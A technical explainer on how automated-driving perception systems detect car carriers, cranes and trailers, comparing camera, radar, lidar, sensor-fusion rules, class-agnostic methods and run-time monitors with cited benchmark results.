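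The formula may also explain less than it seems to, because it gives a better result for any loss with small gradients. Dividing the L1 loss by ℓ would also give a variance of 1/ℓ², and dividing it by 100 would give a lower variance than the dice loss for both vehicles. This is because the derivation assumes the average gradient is zero, so the formula measures how much noise scatters the weights but not how quickly they approach the right values. MonoDLE, one of the six existing detectors, already scales its loss by the size of the box, and it scored 4.6% on large objects at 25% overlap.

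The experiments are better evidence. On the Image2Maps version, replacing the dice loss with Smooth L1, a variant of L1, lowered the large-object score from 35.8% to 31.0%. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, gave 33.2%. The choice of loss therefore changed the score by up to 4.8 points. The score rose more, from 5.6% to 26.3%, when Kumar and colleagues switched from detectors that work in the camera's view to one that uses a map, before they introduced the dice loss. Those detectors also differ in several other ways, so the map may not account for the whole increase.

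The overlap rule also lowers the scores. If a box is correct except that it is e metres too near or too far, and the object measures d metres along the line of sight, the overlap is (d − e) / (d + e). A 25% threshold therefore allows an error of up to 0.6 × d. The box for a 20-metre carrier seen from behind can be off by 12 metres and still count as a detection, but if the carrier is broadside and 2.5 metres deep, the box can be off by only 1.5 metres. A detector that placed the broadside carrier at 98 metres instead of 100 would be scored with a miss and a false alarm, although the car would stop in good time. Detectors can therefore score near zero even when they report the vehicle.

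The supplement to *SeaBird* separates position errors from size errors by replacing parts of each reported box with the true values. At 50% overlap, correcting the positions raised the large-object score of the Image2Maps version from 8.7% to 19.9%, while correcting the sizes raised it only to 9.5%. Correcting the whole box raised the score to 37.0%. The rest of the loss comes from objects with no reported box within 4 metres to correct. Part of that remaining loss is an artefact, because the map labels used in training ended at 50 metres and the benchmark also scores objects further away.

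### Detectors since then

Zhang and colleagues report nuScenes results by class, using a different scoring scheme from *SeaBird*'s. Their detector scores 77.6% on cars, 70.5% on buses, 45.0% on trucks and 26.9% on trailers. A much larger version of the network scored only half a point higher on trailers.

The 44-point gap between buses and trailers probably arises because buses look more alike. Length can't explain it, since the two are similarly long. Buses are closed boxes with windows along the sides and wheels in predictable places, while a trailer may be a box, a tank or an empty platform. Car carriers and cranes are more like trailers in this respect.

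Many new detectors are published without scores for large vehicles. Park and colleagues report results for cars, pedestrians, cyclists and a general vehicle class. *MonoMIP* (2026) projects the image onto horizontal planes at several heights. Its default heights suit a car, and the paper does not claim that they cover objects of any shape. These detectors may work well on trucks, but their published scores give a validation team no evidence that they do.

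Distance makes everything harder. Ghilotti and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, trained one detector of each kind on *TruckDrive* and scored it in three distance bands. These figures average over all classes, from traffic signs to semi-trucks:

| Detector | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only (Far3D) | 35.5% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Lidar only (TransFusion-L) | 30.1% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
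| Lidar and camera (BEVFusion) | 32.3% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

The objects are still visible in the images at long range. The best detector that only had to draw boxes in the image, without estimating distance, scored 43.2% between 150 and 250 metres and 15.3% beyond 250 metres. At long range, the camera-only detector mainly loses the ability to place an object in space. Some of that loss may come from computing limits, which restricted the camera-based networks to processing the images at a third of their resolution.

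### Close range, cargo and duplicate boxes

At short range, a large vehicle may not fit in the camera's image. The cameras on Ghilotti and colleagues' truck have a horizontal field of view of about 53 degrees, so a 20-metre carrier standing broadside fills the view at a distance of 20 metres. If it is any closer, at least one end is outside the image. *MoCA3D* (2026) shows that when an object extends past the border, the predicted corners may collapse towards the border, so the vehicle is predicted to be too short or in the wrong place. *Graph-DETR3D* (2022) measured the effect on two detectors of the time. Accuracy was about 32% for objects within one camera's view and 23% for objects that straddled two, which the image border usually cuts off. *An Efficient Wide-Range Pseudo-3D Vehicle Detection Using A Single Camera* (2023) also lists very large vehicles among the cases where its outlines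 are inaccurate.

When a carrier overflows the image at 20 metres, this matters mainly at low speed. At 130 km/h, a car that close is already far too close to stop. At 50 km/h, it needs about 12 metres to stop, so it can travel another 8 metres, or 0.6 seconds, before it must brake. A tracker that keeps the bounding box from earlier frames can cover that interval, but it can't help if the truck pulls out of a side street close to the car.

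The detector may also recognise what a truck is carrying but not that it is cargo. Futurism's *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* (2021) describes a Tesla Model 3 travelling at more than 80 mph behind a truck loaded with switched-off traffic lights. The car's display showed a continuous stream of traffic lights coming towards it. The software correctly recognised the lights but presumably assumed that traffic lights stand still, so as the truck moved on, it treated each new detection as another light fixed beside the road. The car did not appear to brake. The video shows the display but not what the planner received, so it is evidence that the software misread the cargo, not that it missed the truck.

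A car carrier's cargo is harder to interpret because the system is designed to recognise cars on a road. According to Park and colleagues, some detectors estimate distance partly by assuming that vehicles stand on the road surface. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a car on the carrier's lower deck has its wheels 0.7 metres up, the line of sight to those wheels meets the road at twice the car's real distance. A car 60 metres away therefore appears to be 120 metres away. A car on the upper deck may have its wheels above the camera, in which case the line never meets the road. Apparent size would give roughly the right distance for both cars. The network's estimate depends on how it weights these two cues, which agree in ordinary traffic but conflict here.

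A detection network often produces several boxes for one object, so most systems then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it or lie too close. In their KITTI-360 tests, Kumar and colleagues used a distance of 4 metres between box centres for every class, which suits cars. If one box covers the front half of a 20-metre carrier and another covers the rear half, their centres are about 10 metres apart, so the system keeps both and reports two vehicles. Two carried cars, one above the other, have centres about 2 metres apart, so the system deletes one of them.

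The split does little harm if the nearer box is in the right place. The deletion can be dangerous because the box that remains may be the upper car's, which the filter for bridges and signs may then discard. The upper car is often easier to detect because ramps and posts hide less of it. Setting a different distance for each kind of vehicle would help, but the system would first have to identify the vehicle as a car carrier.

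### Radar: too little height, too many stationary objects

Radar measures distance and relative speed well without needing to recognise an object, but ordinary automotive radar measures height poorly. Consider the example of a radar half a metre above the road and a bridge with its underside at 5 metres. At 81 metres, the stopping distance from 130 km/h, the bridge is about 3.2 degrees above the radar's horizontal and the middle of a trailer's side is about 1.4 degrees above it. To distinguish them by height, the radar has to separate directions less than 2 degrees apart. At 150 metres the difference is about 1 degree, and a road that climbs at 2 percent shifts both angles by slightly more than that.

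Radar can't use speed to tell a stopped truck from a bridge, sign or barrier either, because anything stationary approaches the car at the car's own speed. Bridges and signs far outnumber stopped trucks, so developers have often told the software to ignore stationary returns unless something else confirms them. Ford's cruise control follows a version of this rule above 65 mph. Under such a rule, the software keeps tracking a carrier that brakes to a halt in front of the car, but ignores an unconfirmed return from one that had already stopped before the radar could detect it.

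The same filter can remove a crossing trailer even though it is moving. Radar measures only the part of an object's speed that points towards or away from the sensor, and a trailer driving straight across the road has almost none, so it resembles a wall in the radar data. This may have happened at Delray Beach.

Newer radars, known as 4D radars, measure elevation as well as distance, bearing and speed. In *Horizon3D*, Bang, Baek and colleagues (2026) combine one with cameras and report better results than earlier radar-camera methods on TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks. They also point out that a distant object produces only a few radar returns. The elevation of two or three points may show that something stands on the road, but not how long or tall it is.

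### Lidar: gaps and thin structures

Lidar measures distance without assuming a vehicle's height, but only where a laser pulse hits something. The long-range lidars in *TruckDrive* spread about 100 scan lines over 30 degrees, so the lines are 0.4 metres apart at 80 metres and about 1 metre apart at 200. The side of a box trailer, from 1.1 to 4 metres above the road, gets about seven lines at 80 metres and three at 200. A deck rail 20 centimetres deep on an empty carrier gets one line at most, and even at 80 metres it may fall between two. The tubes of a lattice boom are thinner still, and most pulses aimed at the boom pass through it.

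*AevaScenes* (2026) shows how much detection depends on these returns. It uses a lidar that also measures the speed of each point, and groups vehicles by how many points they reflected. For vehicles 200 to 400 metres away with 5 to 10 points each, adding the speed measurements raised AP by 26 to 33 percentage points with a single scan, but by only 6 to 7 percentage points with five scans combined. So few points are evidently hard to interpret alone, but more scans or another kind of measurement makes up for much of the shortage.

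Software can discard the lidar points that do come back from a vehicle. Many systems first delete returns from the road surface, and a simple method treats the lowest point in each patch of ground as road. A lidar mounted 1.8 metres above the road with scan lines 0.3 degrees apart has one line meeting the road at 80 metres and the next at about 104. Most patches between those distances contain no road points. If a trailer stands there, the lowest point may be the bottom edge of its side, and the software treats that edge as a rise in the road and deletes it. More careful methods fit a smooth surface to the whole road, which avoids this mistake but has trouble with ramps and crests.

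Lidar pulses that pass under the trailer, between its axles, cause a different error. They hit the road on the far side, and software that marks space as free wherever a pulse has travelled then records a clear path under the trailer. The space near the ground is clear, but the car is too tall to fit through the gap.

Next, a clustering step joins neighbouring points into objects. If the joining distance is small, an empty carrier may break up into a cab, wheels and rails, and the software may discard the smallest groups as noise. If it is large, the carrier may merge with the crash barrier beside it and be mistaken for part of the roadside. Learned lidar detectors skip these hand-written steps, but a closed-set lidar detector has the same trouble with unfamiliar shapes as a camera detector. This is one reason for occupancy methods, which report filled space without naming the object.

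Benchmarks can hide missing sensor returns. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) sets out the nuScenes scoring rules, which exclude any labelled object that has no lidar or radar return. A crane boom that reflected nothing would be left out instead of counted as a miss. The rules also score vehicles only up to 50 metres away, which is less than the distance a car needs to stop from 130 km/h.

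### Rules for combining sensors

Because the sensors fail for different reasons, a second one can catch what the first misses. Whether it does depends on the fusion rule. Here are the two simplest rules, applied to a camera and a radar:

| Situation | Camera reports an obstacle | Radar reports an obstacle | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped truck, clearly visible | yes | yes | brakes | brakes |
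| Empty car carrier at dusk | no | yes | hits the carrier | brakes |
| Bridge overhead | no | yes | drives on | brakes for nothing |
| Picture of a truck on a billboard | yes | no | drives on | brakes for nothing |

Requiring both sensors to agree removes the false alarms, but a miss by either one then cancels a correct report from the other. The automatic emergency braking in the Delray Beach car required this agreement. Accepting a report from either sensor catches the carrier but brings back every false alarm from both.

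The carrier and the bridge produce the same pair of yes-or-no sensor reports, so no rule that uses only those reports can brake for one and ignore the other. Telling them apart takes more information, such as an elevation measurement, a map that marks bridges or a camera that can detect an object without identifying its type. This is an argument for fusing raw or lightly processed data, because a camera response below the detection threshold could still support a strong radar return if the software hasn't discarded it.

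Developers can also vary the response, so that a report from one sensor might make the car ease off while it gathers more evidence, and full braking might require reports from two. Easing off shortens the stopping distance if the obstacle is real and does little harm otherwise. However, the sensor must report early, and the slowing can annoy passengers on a road with many bridges.

A learned fusion network learns how to treat an object that only one sensor detects from its training data, where the sensors usually agree and such examples may be few. A validation team can test what it learned by removing the camera or lidar data for a known truck and checking whether the network still reports the truck. How much a second sensor reduces misses overall depends on how often both sensors fail together, and dusk, rain or a vehicle's open frame may affect both at once.

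### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla, the best-known supporter of relying on cameras, began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar together.

Supporters of cameras can argue that radar produces so many false alarms that it needs a filter, which may also remove returns from real obstacles. The two Florida cars that drove under trailers both had radar. Lidar adds cost, and Bang and colleagues also note that it is vulnerable to bad weather. Cameras can also do well on benchmarks. At up to 50 metres, the camera-only detector in *TruckDrive* scored higher than the lidar and fusion detectors. On the KITTI-360 test set, the best version of SeaBird scored 37.1% at 25% overlap, against 30.6% for the better of two lidar detectors. Both lidar detectors date from 2019, however, and the scores average large objects with cars.

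The argument for using several sensors is based on detection at long range. Between 150 and 250 metres, the camera-only detector in *TruckDrive* scored 0.3% and the lidar detector 22.3%. Ghilotti and colleagues estimate that a loaded truck at 120 km/h needs 150 to 200 metres to stop, so detection at this range matters most for such a truck. The comparison is limited because it used one network of each kind, reduced image resolution and an average over all classes. It supports lidar more than sensor fusion, because adding cameras to lidar raised the score at this range by less than half a percentage point.

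The argument about distance seems stronger for unusual large vehicles. A single-camera system estimates a car carrier's distance largely from what it has learned about the size of such vehicles, and its training data contain few of them. Lidar and radar can measure distance without that knowledge, but this helps little if the fusion rule requires the camera to recognise the vehicle first. Zhang and colleagues, whose own detector uses one camera, recommend backing up such systems with other sensors where feasible.

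No published test compares cameras, radar and lidar on car carriers or cranes. A team could run one by recording the same vehicles with all three sensors and scoring each sensor separately, at the distances where the car would have to start braking. Bounding boxes a metre or two out of place should count as detections, because they would still make the car stop.

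## Detecting an obstacle without knowing what it is

A car can stop for a car carrier without identifying it. The planner only needs a signal that something fills the lane ahead and leaves no room to pass underneath. Class-agnostic detection reports that space is occupied without naming what occupies it. An object doesn't have to resemble anything in the training data to be detected, which removes the main weakness of a closed-set detector. But the software has to separate obstacles from everything else in the sensor data, including the road surface, bridges, branches and exhaust fumes.

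### Methods that need no class

The table lists the main methods. The last row is a plain large-object classifier, which can run on top of any of the others.

| Method | Input | Processing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar clustering | Lidar points | Removes the road surface, then joins neighbouring points | Unnamed groups of points, each with a position and size |
| Occupancy grid | Lidar or radar returns over time | Divides the surroundings into cells, and raises or lowers each cell's probability as returns come in | Probability that each cell is occupied |
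| Learned occupancy network | Usually camera images | Estimates the contents of every small cube of space (voxel), including hidden ones | Grid of voxels, each empty or labelled with a class |
| Free-space estimation | Camera image or lidar scan | Follows the road surface outwards until it ends | Boundary of the area the car can drive on |
| Anomaly segmentation | Camera image or lidar scan | Scores how badly each pixel or point fits the known classes | Map of anomaly scores |
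| Open-vocabulary detection | Camera image and a list of words | Compares regions of the image with the words | Regions labelled with the best-matching word |
| Large-object classifier | A region reported by one of the methods above | Estimates whether the region belongs to a large obstacle | Yes or no, or a score |

As described earlier, lidar clustering fails mainly when an open frame breaks up into small groups or the lower edge of a trailer disappears along with the road surface. An occupancy grid treats each cell separately, so it doesn't have to decide where one object ends and the next begins. Its weak point is height, because many grids are flat maps and the software has to discard high returns before it fills in the cells. It must discard enough of them that bridges don't register as obstacles, but discarding too many also removes a crane's boom.

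Learned occupancy networks keep the height, but most still attach a class to each voxel. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* that such networks tend to force unknown objects into known categories. Labelling a crane as a building does little harm, because the car stops for buildings too, but it is dangerous to label the crane's voxels as empty or as something the planner will drive over. *OccAny* (2026) adds that existing networks generalise poorly beyond the places and camera arrangements in their training data.

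Free-space estimation can overestimate the clear distance when road is visible under a vehicle. Suppose a camera 1.4 metres above the road faces a trailer 40 metres away, with its lower edge at 1.1 metres. The line of sight that just passes under that edge meets the road 187 metres from the camera. If the software follows the road up the image until something interrupts it, and assumes that this object stands on the road, it places the end of the free space at 187 metres instead of 40.

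Anomaly segmentation looks for anything that was missing from the training data. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) uses this criterion to distinguish anomalies from obstacles, which are present in the training data. A loaded car carrier fits neither category well, because it is an unusual vehicle made largely of familiar parts. The pixels on the carried cars match the class "car", so their anomaly score may stay low. A crane's boom is a better candidate for anomaly segmentation.

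Open-vocabulary detectors use models such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs to score how well an image matches a phrase. Developers can add "car transporter" to the list of words without collecting labelled examples, but the result depends on which words they think of and what score they accept as a match. In *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues combine CLIP with lidar clustering. Their software finds the road in the camera image, clusters the lidar points above it, and removes the clusters that a closed-set lidar detector recognises. CLIP then compares the image of each remaining cluster with 16 words, and the software reports an unknown object if every word scores below 0.25. It flagged a container on the road, but the researchers had no labels for unknown objects and could judge the results only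 by eye. The software also ignores clusters of fewer than 30 points, and an empty carrier may not return that many at long range.

A large-object classifier checks whether a region reported by another method contains a large object. A positive result could justify braking on weaker evidence, whatever the object is. The classifier is likely to fail when it measures only the visible part of a vehicle. If an empty carrier's cab and rear wheels form two separate clusters, each may be smaller than a car. Bridges and sign gantries are also large, so size doesn't distinguish these harmless structures from obstacles. The classifier also can't detect a vehicle that the other method never reported.

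Developers can combine these methods with ordinary detectors. Aurora (2021), a developer of self-driving trucks, describes a rule it calls "No Measurement Left Behind". Its software first attributes as many measurements as it can to known objects, scenery, exhaust or sensor artefacts. It tags the rest as generic objects and tracks those that move. In Aurora's example, a box falls from a pickup truck, and the automated vehicle stops for it without classifying it. Aurora gives no miss or false-alarm rates, but warns that a car may stop suddenly if its software mistakes exhaust for an obstacle.

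### Test results for unknown objects

Tests since 2025 suggest that learned methods can't yet reliably separate unknown objects from familiar ones. One common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown point gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen known one, which is 50% for guessing. Another is the share of known points that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown points.

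For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) placed objects such as chairs and computer monitors on quiet roads and recorded them with lidar. Zhang, Duan and colleagues inserted synthetic objects into two existing datasets and also used some of the STU recordings. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded real objects by day and night, and in rain and snow. The table shows the method with the highest AUROC in each of the two lidar studies, and the results of the occupancy network that Zhang, Duan and colleagues developed.

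| Test | AUROC | Ordinary points flagged when 95% of unknown points are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nekrasov and colleagues, real objects | 86.7% | 58% |
| Zhang, Duan and colleagues, synthetic objects, first dataset | 65.5% | not given |
| Zhang, Duan and colleagues, synthetic objects, second dataset | 47.9% | not given |
| Zhang, Duan and colleagues, real objects | 65.4% | not given |
| Yan and colleagues, real objects | 91.7% | 33% |

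A method with an AUROC of 91.7% can still produce mostly false reports, because unknown points are very rare. The test scans in *DriveOSS* average about 300 each. In a scan with 100,000 ordinary points, a method that catches 95% of the unknown points and flags 33% of the ordinary ones produces 285 correct reports and about 33,000 false ones. The overlap between the flagged points and the unknown ones is below 1%. Yan and colleagues measured an overlap of 1.07% for their best method. Adding camera images to one lidar network lowered its AUROC under all five scoring methods they tried, although it improved recognition of known classes on ordinary scenes.

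These scores don't directly measure how often a car would miss an obstacle or brake unnecessarily. A system would group the points and compare successive scans before it braked, which should remove many false reports. The tests also penalise errors that may not matter for braking. In one of Nekrasov and colleagues' examples, the network confidently labels a chair on the road as "other vehicle". The benchmark counts this as a failure, but a car relying on that label would probably still brake.

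In *ProOOD*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to rare classes. A network trained on few examples of cyclists represents them only vaguely and may mistake a piece of clothing for one. Strengthening the network's representation of rare classes and scoring each voxel by its similarity to typical examples improved detection of synthetic unknown objects by 19.3 percentage points, on a measure that tolerates small position errors. The same weakness could affect detection of car carriers.

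Large vehicles are almost absent from the two lidar datasets. The typical unknown object in STU is less than a metre tall. *DriveOSS* lists six categories of unknown objects, such as furniture, packaging and tools, and none of them includes large vehicles, while trucks are a known class. (CODA, another dataset of unusual road objects, includes some that may also appear in the training data.)

Occupancy benchmarks have a similar gap. *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses Occ3D-nuScenes, which sorts voxels into 17 categories, including one for general objects that fit no named class. Networks train on labelled examples of that category, so in practice it is another known class. Trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles have their own classes, so almost none of the general objects should be large vehicles. Even a perfect score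 in that category would be weak evidence that a network can detect cranes. The grid also extends only 40 metres from the car, about half the distance needed to stop from 130 km/h.

### What a lidar algorithm can guarantee

An algorithm simple enough to analyse mathematically is an alternative to a learned detector. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves which obstacles an existing lidar algorithm, Depth Clustering, will separate from the road.

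The algorithm examines the lidar points one vertical column at a time, starting with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the road. It calculates the slope between each point and the one below it:

slope = arctan(Δz / Δx)

Here Δz is the difference in height between the two points and Δx is the horizontal distance between them. The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one point to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point and every point above it in the column as obstacles.

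Bansal and colleagues prove that the algorithm detects an upright obstacle on a flat road if at least two beams in a column hit it. The slope has to rise from 0 to 90 degrees within two steps, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more, far above the 10-degree threshold. If just one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only when the slope from the last road point exceeds 10 degrees.

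They then calculate the smallest obstacle that a 64-beam lidar can detect when mounted 2.18 metres above the road. Within the sensor's 75-metre range, the minimum detectable height stays below half a metre, a small fraction of a truck's height. This holds for obstacles that are upright, lean at 60 degrees, or have their lower edge 27 centimetres above the road.

The guarantee holds only if every beam that meets a solid object returns a usable signal, which excludes fog, heavy dust and surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 18 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle, so the roof lidar can't cover the nearest 6.7 metres. Further proofs extend the result to sloping roads and small errors in measured distance.

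An open frame can fall outside the guarantee even in clear weather. Several beams in each column hit the side of a box trailer, and two are enough to detect it. But a single deck rail on an empty carrier might be 20 centimetres deep, 0.9 metres above the road and 40 metres away. If the beams are evenly spaced, at most one in each column hits that rail. The beam below it passes under the rail and meets the road about 18 metres further on. The slope between the two points is only about 3 degrees, so the algorithm treats the rail as road. It should still detect the carrier's wheels and cab, but the space between them could appear clear.

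Bansal and colleagues also specify that, to prevent a collision, a detector must report the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. Because underestimating the distance is safe, they limit only overestimates, to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance. In their test, the reported obstacle also had to cover at least 75% of the true obstacle's width. This works well for a car seen from behind, where the uncovered part is less than half a metre wide. On a 20-metre carrier seen side-on, the uncovered part could be 5 metres wide, which is wider than a lane.

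The report doesn't need a class, and their argument for this is short. A path is safe if the car's position x stays outside every obstacle O at each moment t:

x(t) ∉ O₁(t) ∪ O₂(t) ∪ … ∪ Oₘ(t)

The planner needs only the combined area that obstacles occupy, so the software doesn't have to identify each obstacle or separate it from the others. But that area changes with time, and predicting where it will be two seconds from now is easier when the obstacles have been classified. When the software can't measure an obstacle's speed reliably, Bansal and colleagues propose that it assume a high speed, which is safe but makes the car very cautious.

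Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. Of these, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the roof lidar to cover. Automatic scoring accepted 7,402 as detected and listed the other 163 as possible misses. After inspecting those by eye, the researchers attributed 153 to labels larger than the real object and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no misses. They may be right, but an independent review would have made the result stronger. The ten split detections came from consecutive frames of one vehicle, so the total counts the same obstacle again in each frame, and the number of separate encounters must be much smaller.

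The more serious limitation is that the test measured only missed obstacles, so an algorithm that marked everything as an obstacle would also have passed. Bansal and colleagues leave precision and how a car should react to the reports to future work. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses collision avoidance when the main detector fails.

The sensor's range also limits the car's speed. With the permitted distance error, an obstacle reported at 75 metres may be only 71 metres away. If the system takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car can stop within 71 metres from about 108 km/h, but not from 130 km/h.

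### Monitoring the main detector

A class-agnostic method can also run alongside an ordinary detector and check the detector's object list for misses. Such a run-time monitor doesn't need accurate boxes, because it only has to flag occupied space where the list has no object.

Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, built a monitor of this kind from lidar data. It estimates the height of the road by following each column of points upwards until the slope exceeds 5 degrees. Any point clearly above the road but below a set ceiling counts as an obstacle, and the monitor ignores points above the ceiling because the car can pass under them. Points close to the road surface are ambiguous, so the monitor also uses two neural networks to assess them, one for lidar and one for camera images.

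The networks can add obstacle points but can't remove any that the height rule has classified as obstacles with high confidence. A network trained without examples of cranes therefore can't erase a boom that the lidar measured clearly. The height rule should also detect the deck rail that Depth Clustering treats as road, provided a beam hits it. The monitor converts the remaining points into an occupancy grid and compares the grid with the object list.

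Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor on 3,046 objects from a public dataset recorded by the ride-hailing company Lyft. On its own, the monitor missed 4 of them, or 0.13%, and raised 59 false alarms, about 2% of its reports. All four missed objects were largely hidden behind cars that the monitor had detected. The false alarms came from overhanging branches, spray behind a car and vegetation at the edge of the road.

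They also combined the monitor with PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, at five confidence thresholds:

| Threshold | Misses, detector alone | False alarms, detector alone | Misses with monitor | False alarms with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 4 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |

The monitor reduced the misses to four at every threshold. The results are strong, but the test covered only the 36 metres ahead of the car. With a half-second delay before braking, a car can stop within that distance from about 73 km/h. The test also counted any overlap with a labelled object as a detection, so a return from one wheel of a trailer would have been enough. The detector and the monitor use the same lidar, so both could miss an open frame that reflects too little light.

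In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) instead compare two object lists, one from a camera and one from lidar. Their monitor raises an alarm when the lists disagree about a zone around the car, and it adjusts this zone to the car's speed and steering. They tested it only with a model car in a laboratory. The method depends on at least one detector finding the object, because if both miss a crane, the lists agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

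### Choosing the threshold

With PointPillars alone, each further reduction in the threshold adds more false alarms per miss avoided. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 avoids 56 misses and adds 36 false alarms. Going from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 5 false alarms per miss avoided, and going from 0.2 to 0.1 adds more than 50. Adding the monitor at a threshold of 0.5 avoids 86 misses and adds 53 false alarms, which is a much better trade-off than lowering the threshold below 0.3. However, averages can hide serious changes in individual scenes. In one scene, raising the threshold by 0.1 made the detector lose an entire truck directly ahead.

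Crane booms make the choice harder because they are so much rarer than bridges. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 kilometres of motorway, passes under 50,000 bridges and meets 10 booms hanging across its lane. With invented but plausible detection rates, the result might look like this:

| Threshold | Booms detected | Unwanted braking for bridges | Distance per unwanted braking | Share of braking that is justified |
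|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 of 10 | 5 times (0.01% of bridges) | 20,000 km | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 50 times (0.1%) | 2,000 km | 14% |
| 0.2 | 9 of 10 | 500 times (1%) | 200 km | 2% |

At the lowest threshold, the system correctly ignores 99% of bridges, but nearly all its braking is unwanted. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 detects one more boom and adds 450 unwanted brakings. If every missed boom leads to a collision, and a rear-end crash is equally serious, the change is worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 450 of these brakings causes a crash. If an attentive driver would avoid nine out of ten of the missed booms, the limit falls to 1 in 4,500. A driver-assistance system can therefore use a higher threshold than a robotaxi, but only if its drivers are attentive.

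A team making this calculation needs to know how often unwanted braking causes crashes. Regulators' crash investigations give only indirect evidence. The NTSB's BlueCruise report, for instance, shows that worry about false alarms shaped Ford's design, but the team can't derive a rate from that worry. Crash reports alone can't supply the rate either, because they omit cases where a car brakes for a bridge and isn't hit.

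Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once. As with the fusion rules, that takes extra information about the object.

### What the software loses without a class

Knowing an object's class helps the software predict how it will move. Suppose a crane is standing on the verge, 3 metres from the car's lane. If the software cannot classify the crane and assumes that it could move sideways at 10 metres per second, the crane could reach the lane in 0.3 seconds. A car that planned for this could never pass at normal speed. If the software recognises the crane as a heavy vehicle that accelerates at no more than 1 metre per second squared, the crane would need about 2.4 seconds. Tracking can show that an unclassified object is standing still, but not how quickly it could start moving.

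Without an object's class, the software also lacks information about which parts of the object can move separately. If a crane's upper structure turns once a minute on a stationary chassis, the tip of a boom 15 metres from the pivot moves at about 1.6 metres per second. A tracker that assigns one speed to the whole object will get either the boom or the chassis wrong. An occupancy grid can represent both, but it provides no basis for predicting that the boom will follow an arc. The same problem arises when a truck turns and its trailer cuts across the inside of the bend.

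The software has to determine whether the car will fit under an overhang. The voxels in Occ3D-nuScenes are 0.4 metres high, and one layer extends from 1.4 to 1.8 metres. Booms with undersides at 1.45 and 1.75 metres both have their lowest point in that layer. A car 1.5 metres tall would hit the first and pass under the second, but the grid can't distinguish them, so the car has to stop for both. Smaller voxels would help with a stationary boom, but they wouldn't show that a boom, unlike a bridge, may be about to come down.

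## Why a large-object classifier is hard to validate

To score a large-object classifier, testers need to know the right answer for every object in the test. Often there is no right answer until someone defines "large", because vehicles come in almost every length from a city car to an articulated truck, with no natural cutoff. Testers can also disagree about where one vehicle ends and another begins. In *Review feedback* from ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development and testing, a reviewer of a draft standard for describing simulated traffic asks whether a trailer is "really a vehicle by itself".

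The minimum length at which a vehicle counts as large affects the measured miss rate. Suppose a system is tested on 200 vehicles longer than 7 metres and misses 4 of them, or 2%. If the team lowers the limit to 5 metres, the test also includes 300 vans. If the system detects them all, its miss rate falls to 0.8%, although the system has not changed. A team should therefore fix the limit before the test and report the results for each type of vehicle.

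### A definition that testers can apply

Testers have to be able to check the definition on the real object, without help from the system under test. For a car 1.5 metres tall, a large obstacle could be anything that meets three conditions:

1. Its longest dimension is at least 6 metres, including everything attached to it.
2. Some part of it is between 0.2 and 1.8 metres above the road, which is the height of the car's body plus a margin.
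3. That part is in the strip of road the car plans to use, widened by half a metre on each side, or could get there before the car has passed.

The 6-metre limit is arbitrary, but the other figures are based on the car. A truck 4 metres tall would need an upper limit of about 4.3 metres, so a low bridge could be an obstacle for the truck but not for the car.

| Object | Longest dimension | Part at car height | In the path | Large obstacle? |
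|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty car carrier standing across the lane | 20 m | Deck rails, wheels | Yes | Yes |
| Crane on the verge, boom 1.6 m above the lane | 20 m | Boom | Yes | Yes |
| The same crane, boom 6 m above the lane | 20 m | Chassis only | No | No, unless the boom can come down in time |
| Bridge with its underside at 5 m | 30 m | Piers only | No | No |
| Empty flatbed trailer standing across the lane | 13 m | Deck, wheels | Yes | Yes |

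The flatbed trailer is the reason for defining size by the longest dimension. Its deck may be only 30 centimetres thick, so the deck's visible area is about 0.75 square metres from behind and almost 4 from the side. A car's rear is 2.7 square metres. If testers defined size by visible area, the same trailer would be smaller than a car's rear when seen from behind and larger when seen from the side.

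Whether a raised boom counts as an obstacle depends on what the crane is doing. A boom that descends at half a metre per second drops from 3 metres to 1.5 in three seconds, which puts it at windscreen height. Testers therefore need to know whether the crane is working. A measurement error of a few centimetres can also change whether a boom near the 1.8-metre limit counts as an obstacle. One solution is to set a band, say from 1.8 to 2.3 metres, in which testers count neither braking nor driving on as an error.

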